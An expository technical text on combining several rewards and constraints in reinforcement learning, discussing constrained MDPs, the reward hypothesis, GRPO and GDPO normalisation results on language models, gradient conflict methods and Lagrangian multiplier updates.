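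A fixed weight is easier to choose when the designer can bound its effect. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of search agents, which look up information before answering a question. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so an attempt whose answer scores 1 always ranks above one whose answer scores 0. The added term can still reverse the order of two attempts whose answer scores differ by less than 0.25, which is tolerable when the second score measures only a preference. To help choose the weight, the researchers applied several candidates to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often the added term reversed the order of two attempts at the same question. The term also provides a training signal when all the attempts at a question receive the same answer score.

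### Why some constrained tasks fit no single reward

The robot's designer might hope that a cleverer reward, something other than deliveries minus weighted bumps, would single out the half-and-half policy. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári took up this question in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), and concluded that a constrained problem cannot in general be turned into an ordinary one with a single reward. An argument for this conclusion has four steps:

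1. The task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward, and in some problems every such policy is random.
2. A single reward assigns a number to each action in each state, and the number depends on nothing else.
3. If a random policy earns the highest possible expected total of these numbers, then so does any deterministic policy that always takes one of the actions the random policy might have taken.
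4. By step 1, none of those deterministic policies solves the task, because each of them either breaks a limit or earns less than it could.

Any single reward that makes the right policy optimal therefore makes a wrong one optimal too. Step 3 holds because a random policy's expected reward is an average over the actions it might take. If one of those actions were worse than another, dropping it would raise the average, so the actions an optimal random policy might take must all be equally good.

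*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that monitors two sites connected by a hub. From the hub it must move to one of the sites, and at a site it can stay or return to the hub. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the hub. One solution is to toss a fair coin at every choice, which results in the system spending a third of its time in each place.

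Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in the hub and a fixed reward for each step at each site. If both sites' rewards are less than 1, the best policy spends half its time in the hub, which leaves too little time for the two sites. If one site's reward is more than 1 and more than the other site's, the system goes to that site and never leaves. If both sites' rewards are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

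Tasks without limits on averages can have the same difficulty. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a system that meets two situations, has the same two actions available in each, and must choose a different action each time. A reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal must make both actions optimal in both situations, so choosing the same action twice is optimal as well. Rewards of this kind also cannot express the task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

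Abel and colleagues then checked how common such tasks are. They generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward made exactly those policies the best. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to score higher than all the others and could have different scores from each other.

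Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for known, finite environments that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both, which is a problem for a designer who does not know where the system will operate. These results cover only deterministic policies and rewards without memory.

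Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter standard, that a reward should rank all policies as the designer would. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the flawed ones correctly too. In their constrained task, any policy that breaks the limit is worse than every policy that meets it. The designer therefore ranks the robot's policy higher as its share of fast runs increases from none to half. Beyond half, the robot breaks its bump limit, and the designer ranks the policy below the all-careful one. A weighted sum can't reproduce this ranking, because as the share of fast runs increases, the sum can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level.

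Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies unless some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. For a constrained task, a single reward can do this only in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or when the two rewards already rank all policies in the same order.

### The case for a single reward

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) defends the single reward. According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a response to it, Silver et al. argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and both caution and appetite for risk. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases and prefer one general method. They are right about weighted combinations, but this does not answer the argument above, because a limit is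 not a weighted combination.

A better reply is that designers rarely need one exact policy. Skalse and Abate concede that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward. If the robot's designer is content with careful driving on every run, a penalty weight of 50 is enough. Whether careful driving is good enough depends on the problem. Under the bump limit alone, it reduces the robot's reward by a quarter. Once the lateness limit of 0.30 is added, neither careful driving nor any other deterministic policy without memory meets both limits.

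Defenders can also question whether it is sensible to want a limit on an average. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) list five conditions on a designer's preferences and prove that a single memoryless reward can represent those preferences if and only if all five hold. Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and constrained problems can violate two of those four.

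One of the two, independence, requires that if a designer prefers one option to another, mixing the same third option into both does not reverse the preference. Under the bump limit of 0.11, the robot's designer prefers always careful to always fast, because always fast breaks the limit. If the robot instead parks on half its runs in both cases, fast and parked runs together earn 5 with 0.10 bumps, which is within the limit, while careful and parked runs earn only 3. The designer now prefers the mix with fast runs, which violates independence because both mixes contain the same share of parked runs.

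The other is continuity, which requires a break-even point. The designer ranks half-and-half above always careful, and always careful above always fast, so some blend of half-and-half and always fast should be exactly as good as always careful. But half-and-half is already at the limit, so adding any amount of fast driving makes it unacceptable, and it goes from better than always careful to worse with no tie in between.

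The strength of this objection depends on where the limit comes from. If the designer chose 0.11 as a rough way to discourage bumps, the reversal is a good reason to use a penalty instead, because a bump does the same harm no matter how many other runs the robot spends parked. But if a building's owner will cancel the contract when bumps exceed 0.11 per run, the limit is a real constraint, and parking on some runs does allow more fast runs.

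The strongest reply rejects step 2 of the argument, which assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the robot keeps a tally that starts at zero. Each run adds an allowance of 0.11 and subtracts that run's chance of a bump, so a careful run raises the tally by 0.09 and a fast run lowers it by 0.09. The designer gives the usual reward for each run and sets a prohibitive penalty for letting the tally fall below zero. The best policy is then to alternate, careful first and then fast, which earns 8 on average and meets the bump limit exactly. This policy is deterministic and comes from a single reward. Memory also solves the monitoring problem, because a system that visits the sites in turn and stays two steps at each divides its time equally among the three places.

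Researchers have developed general methods from this idea. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, which gives the ordinary reward while the tally is positive and minus infinity once it is negative. The 2026 method replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded term based on how the tally changes. The paper's guarantees on how quickly the system learns depend on this change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues include a weight for each requirement in what the system observes. A weight rises while the system is behind on that requirement and falls while it is ahead, and the system learns in training what to do for each combination of weights. The weights have to keep changing after training ends, because the system meets the requirements by switching between behaviours. In a simulation where the system had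 to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 test runs met all four requirements.

The argument therefore does not hold for every possible reward, because a reward can use memory, but it still holds for fixed weights on the original rewards and costs. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that rewards which depend only on state and action, and not on time, cannot express a class of goals that includes constrained problems. A designer who adds a tally still has to specify the limit, because the robot's allowance of 0.11 per run is the bump limit itself. The policy also has more to learn, since the right action in each state now depends on the tally, and every further limit of this kind needs its own tally.

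## Why several reward signals can slow or destabilise training

Training can fail even when the reward weights are sensible and the network can represent a good policy. The weights determine which policy scores highest, but training has to reach that policy in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on how the rewards combine at that moment.

A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of a reward is a list with one entry for each parameter, showing how quickly the expected reward rises as that parameter increases. Each training step estimates the gradient from fresh samples and moves all the parameters a short distance along it. With several rewards, training follows the gradient of their weighted sum, which equals the weighted sum of their individual gradients.

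### Gradients that cancel or drown each other

Suppose the delivery robot's network had only two parameters, one for driving speed and one for the quality of its route planning. Faster driving and better routes both improve deliveries, so the gradient for deliveries might be $(3, 1)$. Slower driving and better routes both reduce bumps, so the gradient for avoiding bumps might be $(-3, 1)$. The speed entries cancel in the sum, $(0, 2)$, so training changes only the route planning.

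We find how fast an objective improves by multiplying its gradient by the step, entry by entry, and adding the results. A step along the deliveries gradient alone improves deliveries at a rate of $3\times3+1\times1=10$. A step along the sum of the two gradients improves deliveries at a rate of $3\times0+1\times2=2$, and the rate for avoiding bumps is also 2. Each objective still improves, but only a fifth as fast as it would with a step along its own gradient.

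Noise makes the slowdown worse. Training estimates each gradient from a limited number of runs, and the random errors in these estimates cancel less than the gradients do. If the two errors are independent and equally large, estimating the sum of the gradients to the same relative precision as either gradient alone takes five times as many runs.

Some cancellation between the gradients of different objectives is unavoidable. On the Pareto front, no small step can improve one objective without harming another, so the gradients have to oppose each other there. Cancellation is harmful when it happens before training reaches the front, because training can then settle on a poor policy even though much better ones exist further away.

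A second problem is scale imbalance. If the designer counts bumps in units that make their gradient ten times as large, it becomes $(-30, 10)$ and the sum becomes $(-27, 11)$. A step along this sum changes deliveries at a rate of $3\times(-27)+1\times11=-70$, so deliveries get worse. A weight of 0.1 on bumps would restore the balance for this step. But the gradients change in size as the network learns, so the same weight may not balance them later.

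Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured an imbalance of about this size in language models. They trained the models without an answer key, using one reward for answers that agreed with the model's other attempts and another for the model's confidence in its own words. When they combined the two rewards directly, the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward, which had almost no influence.

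### How GRPO scores an answer

Many engineers train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Some older methods need a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a question, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

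When there are several rewards, engineers usually add them up before doing this:

$$r^{(j)}=\sum_{k} r_k^{(j)},\qquad A_{\text{GRPO}}^{(j)}=\frac{r^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_k^{(j)}$ is the $k$-th reward of the $j$-th answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this discards information. In its example, the model writes two answers to a question, and each answer can meet two requirements worth 1 point apiece. If one answer meets neither requirement and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages stay the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. Training therefore reinforces an answer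 that meets both requirements no more strongly than an answer that meets one.

Their remedy is group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, or GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)},\qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

It then normalises the sums once more, over all the questions in the batch, so that the size of the updates does not grow with the number of rewards:

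$$\hat A^{(j)}=\frac{A^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Without this last step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge. The table leaves it out, because it does not affect which cases look alike:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
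|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO also changes how much each requirement counts. Suppose that in a group of four answers, the first meets only requirement A, the second and third meet only requirement B, and the fourth meets neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the first and 0.37 to the second and third, because fewer answers met A than B.

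*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that adding rewards before normalising them makes all combinations with the same total indistinguishable. Normalising each reward separately often distinguishes them, but not always. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which the first two meet only the first of two requirements and the third meets only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. They say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately. With equal weights, however, the two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so GDPO gets no training signal either.

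### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues first compared the two methods on tool calling, where a language model must call the right outside programs with the right inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct. The other was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 if not. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, five times with each method. On a public test, the smaller model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and 76.3% and 80.7% of its outputs, respectively, had the right format. The larger model's average accuracy was 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO.

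Another experiment used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This restores the difference between totals of 0 and 1 and totals of 0 and 2, so it should have helped if lost information were the main problem. Instead, the smaller model never learned the format, and its accuracy was 29.3%.

Scale imbalance is a plausible explanation. When the answers in a group differ only in format, ordinary GRPO divides that difference by the group's standard deviation, which brings it to the same scale as differences in other groups. Without the division, a format difference of at most 1 can be outweighed by correctness differences of up to 6 in other groups. If this is right, some of GDPO's gain on tool calling may come from giving format more weight, which a designer could also do by hand.

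The mathematics experiments are a cleaner test because both rewards were either 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 answers per problem.

Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the length limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. A model can shorten its responses long before it can solve harder problems in fewer words. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

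The table gives the accuracy of each model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), followed by the share of its responses over the length limit:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% too long | 29.4%, 6.5% too long |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
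| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% too long | 56.9%, 0.1% too long |

The smallest model scored 6.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO and broke the length limit less often. But its AIME score was no higher than before training, and the two larger models' scores fell. The length limit still lowered accuracy, though by less with GDPO.

Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO is consistently better than GRPO holds in their results for length but not for accuracy. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher than GRPO's in ten, lower in four and equal in one. Most of the four differences in GRPO's favour were less than a percentage point.

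### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

When a model learns brevity at the expense of correctness, lowering the weight on length may have little effect unless the cut is large. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

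For GRPO, part of the reason is that normalisation can cancel the length weight. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, two of them are short and the length weight is $w$. The totals are $w$, $w$, 0 and 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels $w$, so the short answers have an advantage of 0.87 and the long ones −0.87, whether the weight is 0.01 or 1. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward and its results barely changed either.

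Training worked better when the model earned the length reward only for responses that were both short enough and correct. Under the original rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each earned 1 point, so the model could gain as much by giving up early as by solving the problem. Under the conditional reward, a short wrong answer earned nothing, a long correct one earned 1 point, and a short correct one earned 2.

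With this change, correctness fell only slightly early in training. The change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training, but also raised its share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now made overlong responses steadily more common, as intended.

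The higher accuracy therefore came with a looser length limit. A designer who wants short responses mainly to save money may welcome this trade-off, but software that cuts off responses at 4,000 tokens would truncate about one AIME response in eight.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found that a conditional reward can still fail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps and gave correct answers a bonus that grew smoothly as they got shorter. In some runs they also added a length-dependent penalty for wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. After training, the results were:

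| Penalty weight on wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty had one thirtieth the weight of the bonus. Two runs without the penalty started from different random seeds, and one of them also collapsed.

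Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and GRPO inflates even a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage. This explanation is less secure than their results, because the formula they print for these runs deducts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which would encourage longer wrong answers.

They suggest that a smooth bonus for brevity in correct answers can escalate in a similar way if the model compresses its reasoning too far. Their method measures length against a running average of the model's correct answers and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut tokens on MATH-500 by 62% with accuracy close to the original. They also argue that a yes-or-no limit is safer than a smooth bonus, because shortening a response already within the limit earns no extra reward. Liu and colleagues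 used such a limit.

### A third reward

Liu and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. The first version of the task had two rewards, one for the share of tests that a program passed and another for staying within the length limit while passing all of them. The second version added a reward for programs that compiled and ran without errors:

| Problem set | Tests passed, GRPO, 2 then 3 rewards | Tests passed, GDPO, 2 then 3 rewards | Programs with errors, GDPO, 2 then 3 rewards |
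|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2%, 68.1% | 68.3%, 67.8% | 23.5%, 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2%, 65.6% | 65.8%, 65.6% | 13.2%, 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1%, 69.5% | 71.2%, 69.4% | 5.6%, 1.8% |
| Taco | 45.1%, 44.4% | 48.4%, 45.1% | 36.2%, 28.0% |

The third reward made errors rarer on every problem set, as intended. But under GDPO the share of tests passed fell on all four sets, by 3.3 percentage points on Taco, while under GRPO it rose on three of them. With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on every set, but with three they passed almost the same share. GDPO still did better on the other two requirements, with fewer errors and fewer overlong responses throughout.

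A program that crashes usually fails its tests, so the new reward overlaps with the first one. Adding it is therefore only a mild test of what happens as requirements accumulate. A third reward that directly opposed the others might have harmed training much more.

### Independent tests of GDPO

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison with the same two model sizes and a newer version of the public test. GDPO again scored higher than GRPO with 1.5 billion parameters (33.8% against 32.6%), but it scored lower with 3 billion (35.6% against 36.3%). Both gaps are too small for either result to be strong evidence alone, but the second contradicts the claim that GDPO always does better.

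He et al. also identified a weakness in GDPO, which arises because models learn some rewards faster than others. In their GRPO runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was only beginning to rise. Once a model has learned a reward, its answers differ on that reward mostly by chance, but GDPO still scales those differences up to about the size of real ones. In one of their examples, random variation of 0.05 in an already learned reward became an advantage of 1.41, compared with 1.73 for the real difference in the other reward, and this noise was enough to rank the wrong answer first.

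GRPO has this problem too when it divides by a small spread. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the variance doubles the bound. When rewards are normalised separately, each can have this problem independently of the others.

Stage-aware weighting (SAW), the remedy proposed by He and colleagues, gives more weight to rewards that still vary a lot relative to their average. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.6% to 36.6% when added to GDPO, but made almost no difference to that model when added to GRPO.

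Separate normalisation helped more in *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The study trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can write several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and another for speed. The full method scored 90.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without separate normalisation, it scored 85.3% and was slower. An extra training term that made the model more likely to repeat its own correct answers mattered more, as accuracy fell to 80.7% without it.

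Joarder and colleagues also found that separate normalisation was not enough. It corrected the tenfold imbalance between their agreement and confidence rewards, but training still broke down at around step 240 of 340. They had to penalise large changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model's output too uniform. With both measures, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept about 89% of its best GSM8K score to the end of training, while the scores of models trained on either reward alone fell to zero.

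Verma (2026) calls GDPO a failed idea in a chapter title of *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs.

The models in these studies have at most 8 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to larger ones. The benefit of normalisation can also change during training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) tested GRPO on mathematics problems and found that normalisation helped most in the middle of training, especially on harder questions. Noisy gradients could mask the benefit early in training, and the benefit stopped growing late in training.

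### Changing the gradients or tuning the sum

GDPO changes the scores that training uses to calculate a gradient. Other methods calculate a separate gradient for each requirement and deal with conflicts between the gradients directly. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated robots with several safety constraints. It compares gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The delivery robot's original gradients, $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$, have a cosine similarity of −0.8.

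Constraints can disrupt training when they agree as well as when they conflict. Yao and colleagues give the example of a car that has to stay in its lane, avoid collisions and keep above a minimum speed. At some moments the first two constraints require nearly the same change to the policy, so adding their gradients counts one concern twice and makes the car too cautious. The minimum speed may require the opposite change from lane-keeping, which can leave the policy stuck near its starting point.

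The GradS method puts the constraints in random order. It keeps the first, then keeps each later one unless its gradient is too similar or too opposed to that of a constraint already kept. It then picks one of the kept gradients at random, scales it down and uses it with the reward's gradient for the update. The random choice helps training move away from places where a fixed sum would get stuck.

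Yao and colleagues compared this with three simpler rules on tasks that included steering a simulated drone round a circle. The table gives the average over four training algorithms, all of which use Lagrange multipliers, the penalty weights that training itself adjusts. The cost is that of the worst-violated constraint, scaled so that the limit is 1:

| Rule for combining constraints | Two similar constraints: reward, cost | With a conflicting third: reward, cost |
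|---|---|---|
| Add all gradients | 230, 0.84 | 312, 1.75 |
| Use only the worst-violated constraint | 242, 0.84 | 314, 1.70 |
| Pick one at random | 425, 2.21 | 633, 3.06 |
| GradS | 367, 0.92 | 551, 1.01 |

The two similar constraints were a boundary and a maximum speed, and the third was a minimum speed. With all three, adding the gradients yielded little reward and violated one limit by 75%. GradS yielded much more reward and came within 1% of meeting every limit, so the network could represent far better policies than those found by adding the gradients.

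It is less clear that the plain sum was at fault, because GradS also changes the weights. If there are $N$ constraints and GradS keeps $m$ of them, it picks each kept gradient with probability $1/m$ and multiplies it by $m/N$. On average, a kept constraint has $1/N$ of its weight in the plain sum. Smaller weights cannot fully explain GradS's advantage, because picking a constraint at random from all $N$ reduces the average weight by the same factor, yet it broke the limits badly. But the comparison does not show whether a plain sum with smaller, carefully chosen weights would have matched GradS. Yao and colleagues say that averaging the constraint gradients should in principle lead to the best policy, and they attribute the difficulty to how the system explores while it learns.

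Another option is to keep every gradient but remove the parts that conflict. In the robot's unbalanced example, the gradients were $(3,1)$ for deliveries and $(-30,10)$ for avoiding bumps. Removing the part of each that points against the other leaves $(0.6,1.8)$ and $(-6,18)$, which add up to $(-5.4,19.8)$. A small step in this direction improves deliveries at a rate of 3.6, whereas the plain sum made them worse at a rate of 70. Avoiding bumps still improves about a hundred times as fast as deliveries, so the imbalance remains.

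Methods that use the interactions between gradients need extra computation at every step, which is expensive for language models. He and colleagues make this objection to a family of methods in which they include the gradient surgery that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020. They also tested a gradient-based way of setting weights on the tool-calling task:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
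|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed weights | 32.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO, gradient-based weights | 33.4% | 35.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 33.8% | 35.6% |
| GDPO, gradient-based weights | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Gradient-based weights improved three of the four results and worsened the other, each by less than a percentage point. The fixed weights were all equal, so the gains might disappear against tuned ones. A fairer comparison would spend as much compute on tuning the fixed weights as the gradient-based method uses. With two rewards, tuning may be a low-compute alternative, but each additional reward multiplies the combinations to try.

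## Lagrangian methods, which adjust the weights during training

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty weights within a single training run, so the designer does not have to find them by trial and error. Training raises the weight on a cost when the policy exceeds the limit for that cost, and lowers it when the policy stays within the limit. Each of these weights is called a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. The designer still chooses the limits and how fast the multipliers change, and that speed matters a great deal.

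### From a limit to an adjustable penalty

The method starts from the weighted sum of reward and costs, but measures each cost relative to its limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\bigr),\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0$$

This function is the Lagrangian. To see why it captures the limits, imagine a game with two players. The first chooses a policy and wants $\mathcal{L}$ to be large. The second sees that policy, then chooses the multipliers and wants $\mathcal{L}$ to be small. If the policy breaks a limit, the second player can push $\mathcal{L}$ as low as they like with a huge multiplier. If the policy meets every limit, the second player can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves just the reward. The first player should therefore choose the feasible policy with the highest reward, which is the solution of the CMDP:

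$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$$

Training can't follow this order of play, because the second player's reply to any infeasible policy is an infinite multiplier. Lagrangian methods reverse the order. They fix the multipliers, look for the best policy under them, and then adjust the multipliers:

$$\pi_t\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda_t),\qquad \lambda_{k,t+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_{k,t}+\eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi_t)-d_k)\bigr)$$

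The first update is ordinary reinforcement learning, since with fixed multipliers the Lagrangian is a single reward plus a constant. The second changes each multiplier in proportion to how far the policy exceeds the limit, with step size $\eta$. The maximum with zero prevents a negative multiplier, which would reward the system for increasing the quantity being constrained. Finding the best policy again after every small change in the multipliers would take far too long, so most implementations alternate between small updates to the policy and small updates to the multipliers.

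### What strong duality guarantees

Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches with multipliers $\lambda$. The best feasible policy exceeds no limit, so its Lagrangian value is at least its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the multiplier updates search for the lowest such bound.

With only the bump limit of 0.11, the three-mode robot's Lagrangian is $10-0.09\lambda$ for fast driving, $6+0.09\lambda$ for careful driving and $0.11\lambda$ for parking:

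| Multiplier | Fast | Careful | Parked | Upper bound $D(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 22.2 | 8 | 8 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

The lowest bound is 8, which equals the half-and-half policy's reward. When the lowest bound equals the best feasible reward, the problem has strong duality, also called a zero duality gap.

The best feasible reward and the lowest bound can differ. If the robot had to use one mode on every run, the best feasible reward would be 6, but the lowest bound would still be 8. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that a CMDP has no gap if the rewards and costs are bounded, some policy has slack in every constraint (Slater's condition), and the search covers all randomised policies.

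They prove this by examining how the best reward changes with the limits. For any two policies, there is a third whose reward and constraint values all lie the same fraction of the way between theirs. The curve of best reward against a limit therefore never dips below the straight line between two of its points. This means a straight line can touch the curve from above at the chosen limit, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. The multiplier is thus the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened. For the robot, it is 22.2 reward per bump, so raising the limit from 0.11 to 0.12 would add 0.22 to the reward.

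No real network can represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the network's approximation error, with a factor that grows with the multipliers. An imprecise network therefore loses more when satisfying a constraint means giving up more performance. They tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the system had to stay off the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The loss grew as they made the policy distinguish positions less finely, and the coarsest policies never learned the task.

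They also concede that most networks in the literature don't meet the theorem's conditions, because these networks output only an average action and perhaps a spread around it. A robot that uses such a network to choose its speed can vary around a medium speed, but it can't move fast on some runs and carefully on others.

Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a probability may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. The gap is zero only if the range is a single value.

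### The average is right and no single policy is

Strong duality means that the updates can find the right multiplier, but a designer needs a policy. Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at zero, the step size is 10, and training finds the best policy exactly in each round. An all-fast policy exceeds the bump limit by 0.09 and so raises the multiplier by 0.9, while an all-careful policy lowers it by the same amount:

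| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Bumps per run | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all fast | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 21.6 | all fast | 0.20 | 22.5 |
| 26 | 22.5 | all careful | 0.02 | 21.6 |
| 27 | 21.6 | all fast | 0.20 | 22.5 |

After round 25, the multiplier stays around 22.2 and the policy keeps switching indefinitely. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 22.2 but does not stop the switching, because no multiplier makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one.

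Over many rounds, though, the average number of bumps comes close to the limit. The multiplier is the step size times the running total of the excesses. If it never hits zero, the average excess over $N$ rounds is the final multiplier divided by $\eta N$. After 1,000 rounds, the average excess is $21.6/10{,}000$, or about 0.002 bumps, and it keeps shrinking as long as the multiplier stays bounded.

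Calvo-Fullana and three colleagues, the same group that proved the duality gap is zero, also proved a general version of this result. If the updates continue indefinitely and each policy is the best for its multipliers, the system's behaviour over time meets every limit, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They stress that one cannot stop the process at some round and expect a nearly optimal policy.

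They also tested the more common version on their two-site monitoring problem. This version improves the policy only slightly between changes to the multipliers. After 400,000 short runs, the policy was still jumping between always staying at a site and always leaving it. When the multiplier passed the switching point, the policy took roughly 8,000 more runs to respond. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the swings larger than with exact policies.

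The designer could deploy the average by saving every past policy and picking one at random for each run. For a large network, the storage alone makes this impractical. A network with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 saved versions would take 14 terabytes. Averaging the parameters into one network takes little computation, but a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its parameters, so the average of a fast driver and a careful one may drive badly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe finding a compact network for the average policy as a difficult problem in itself.

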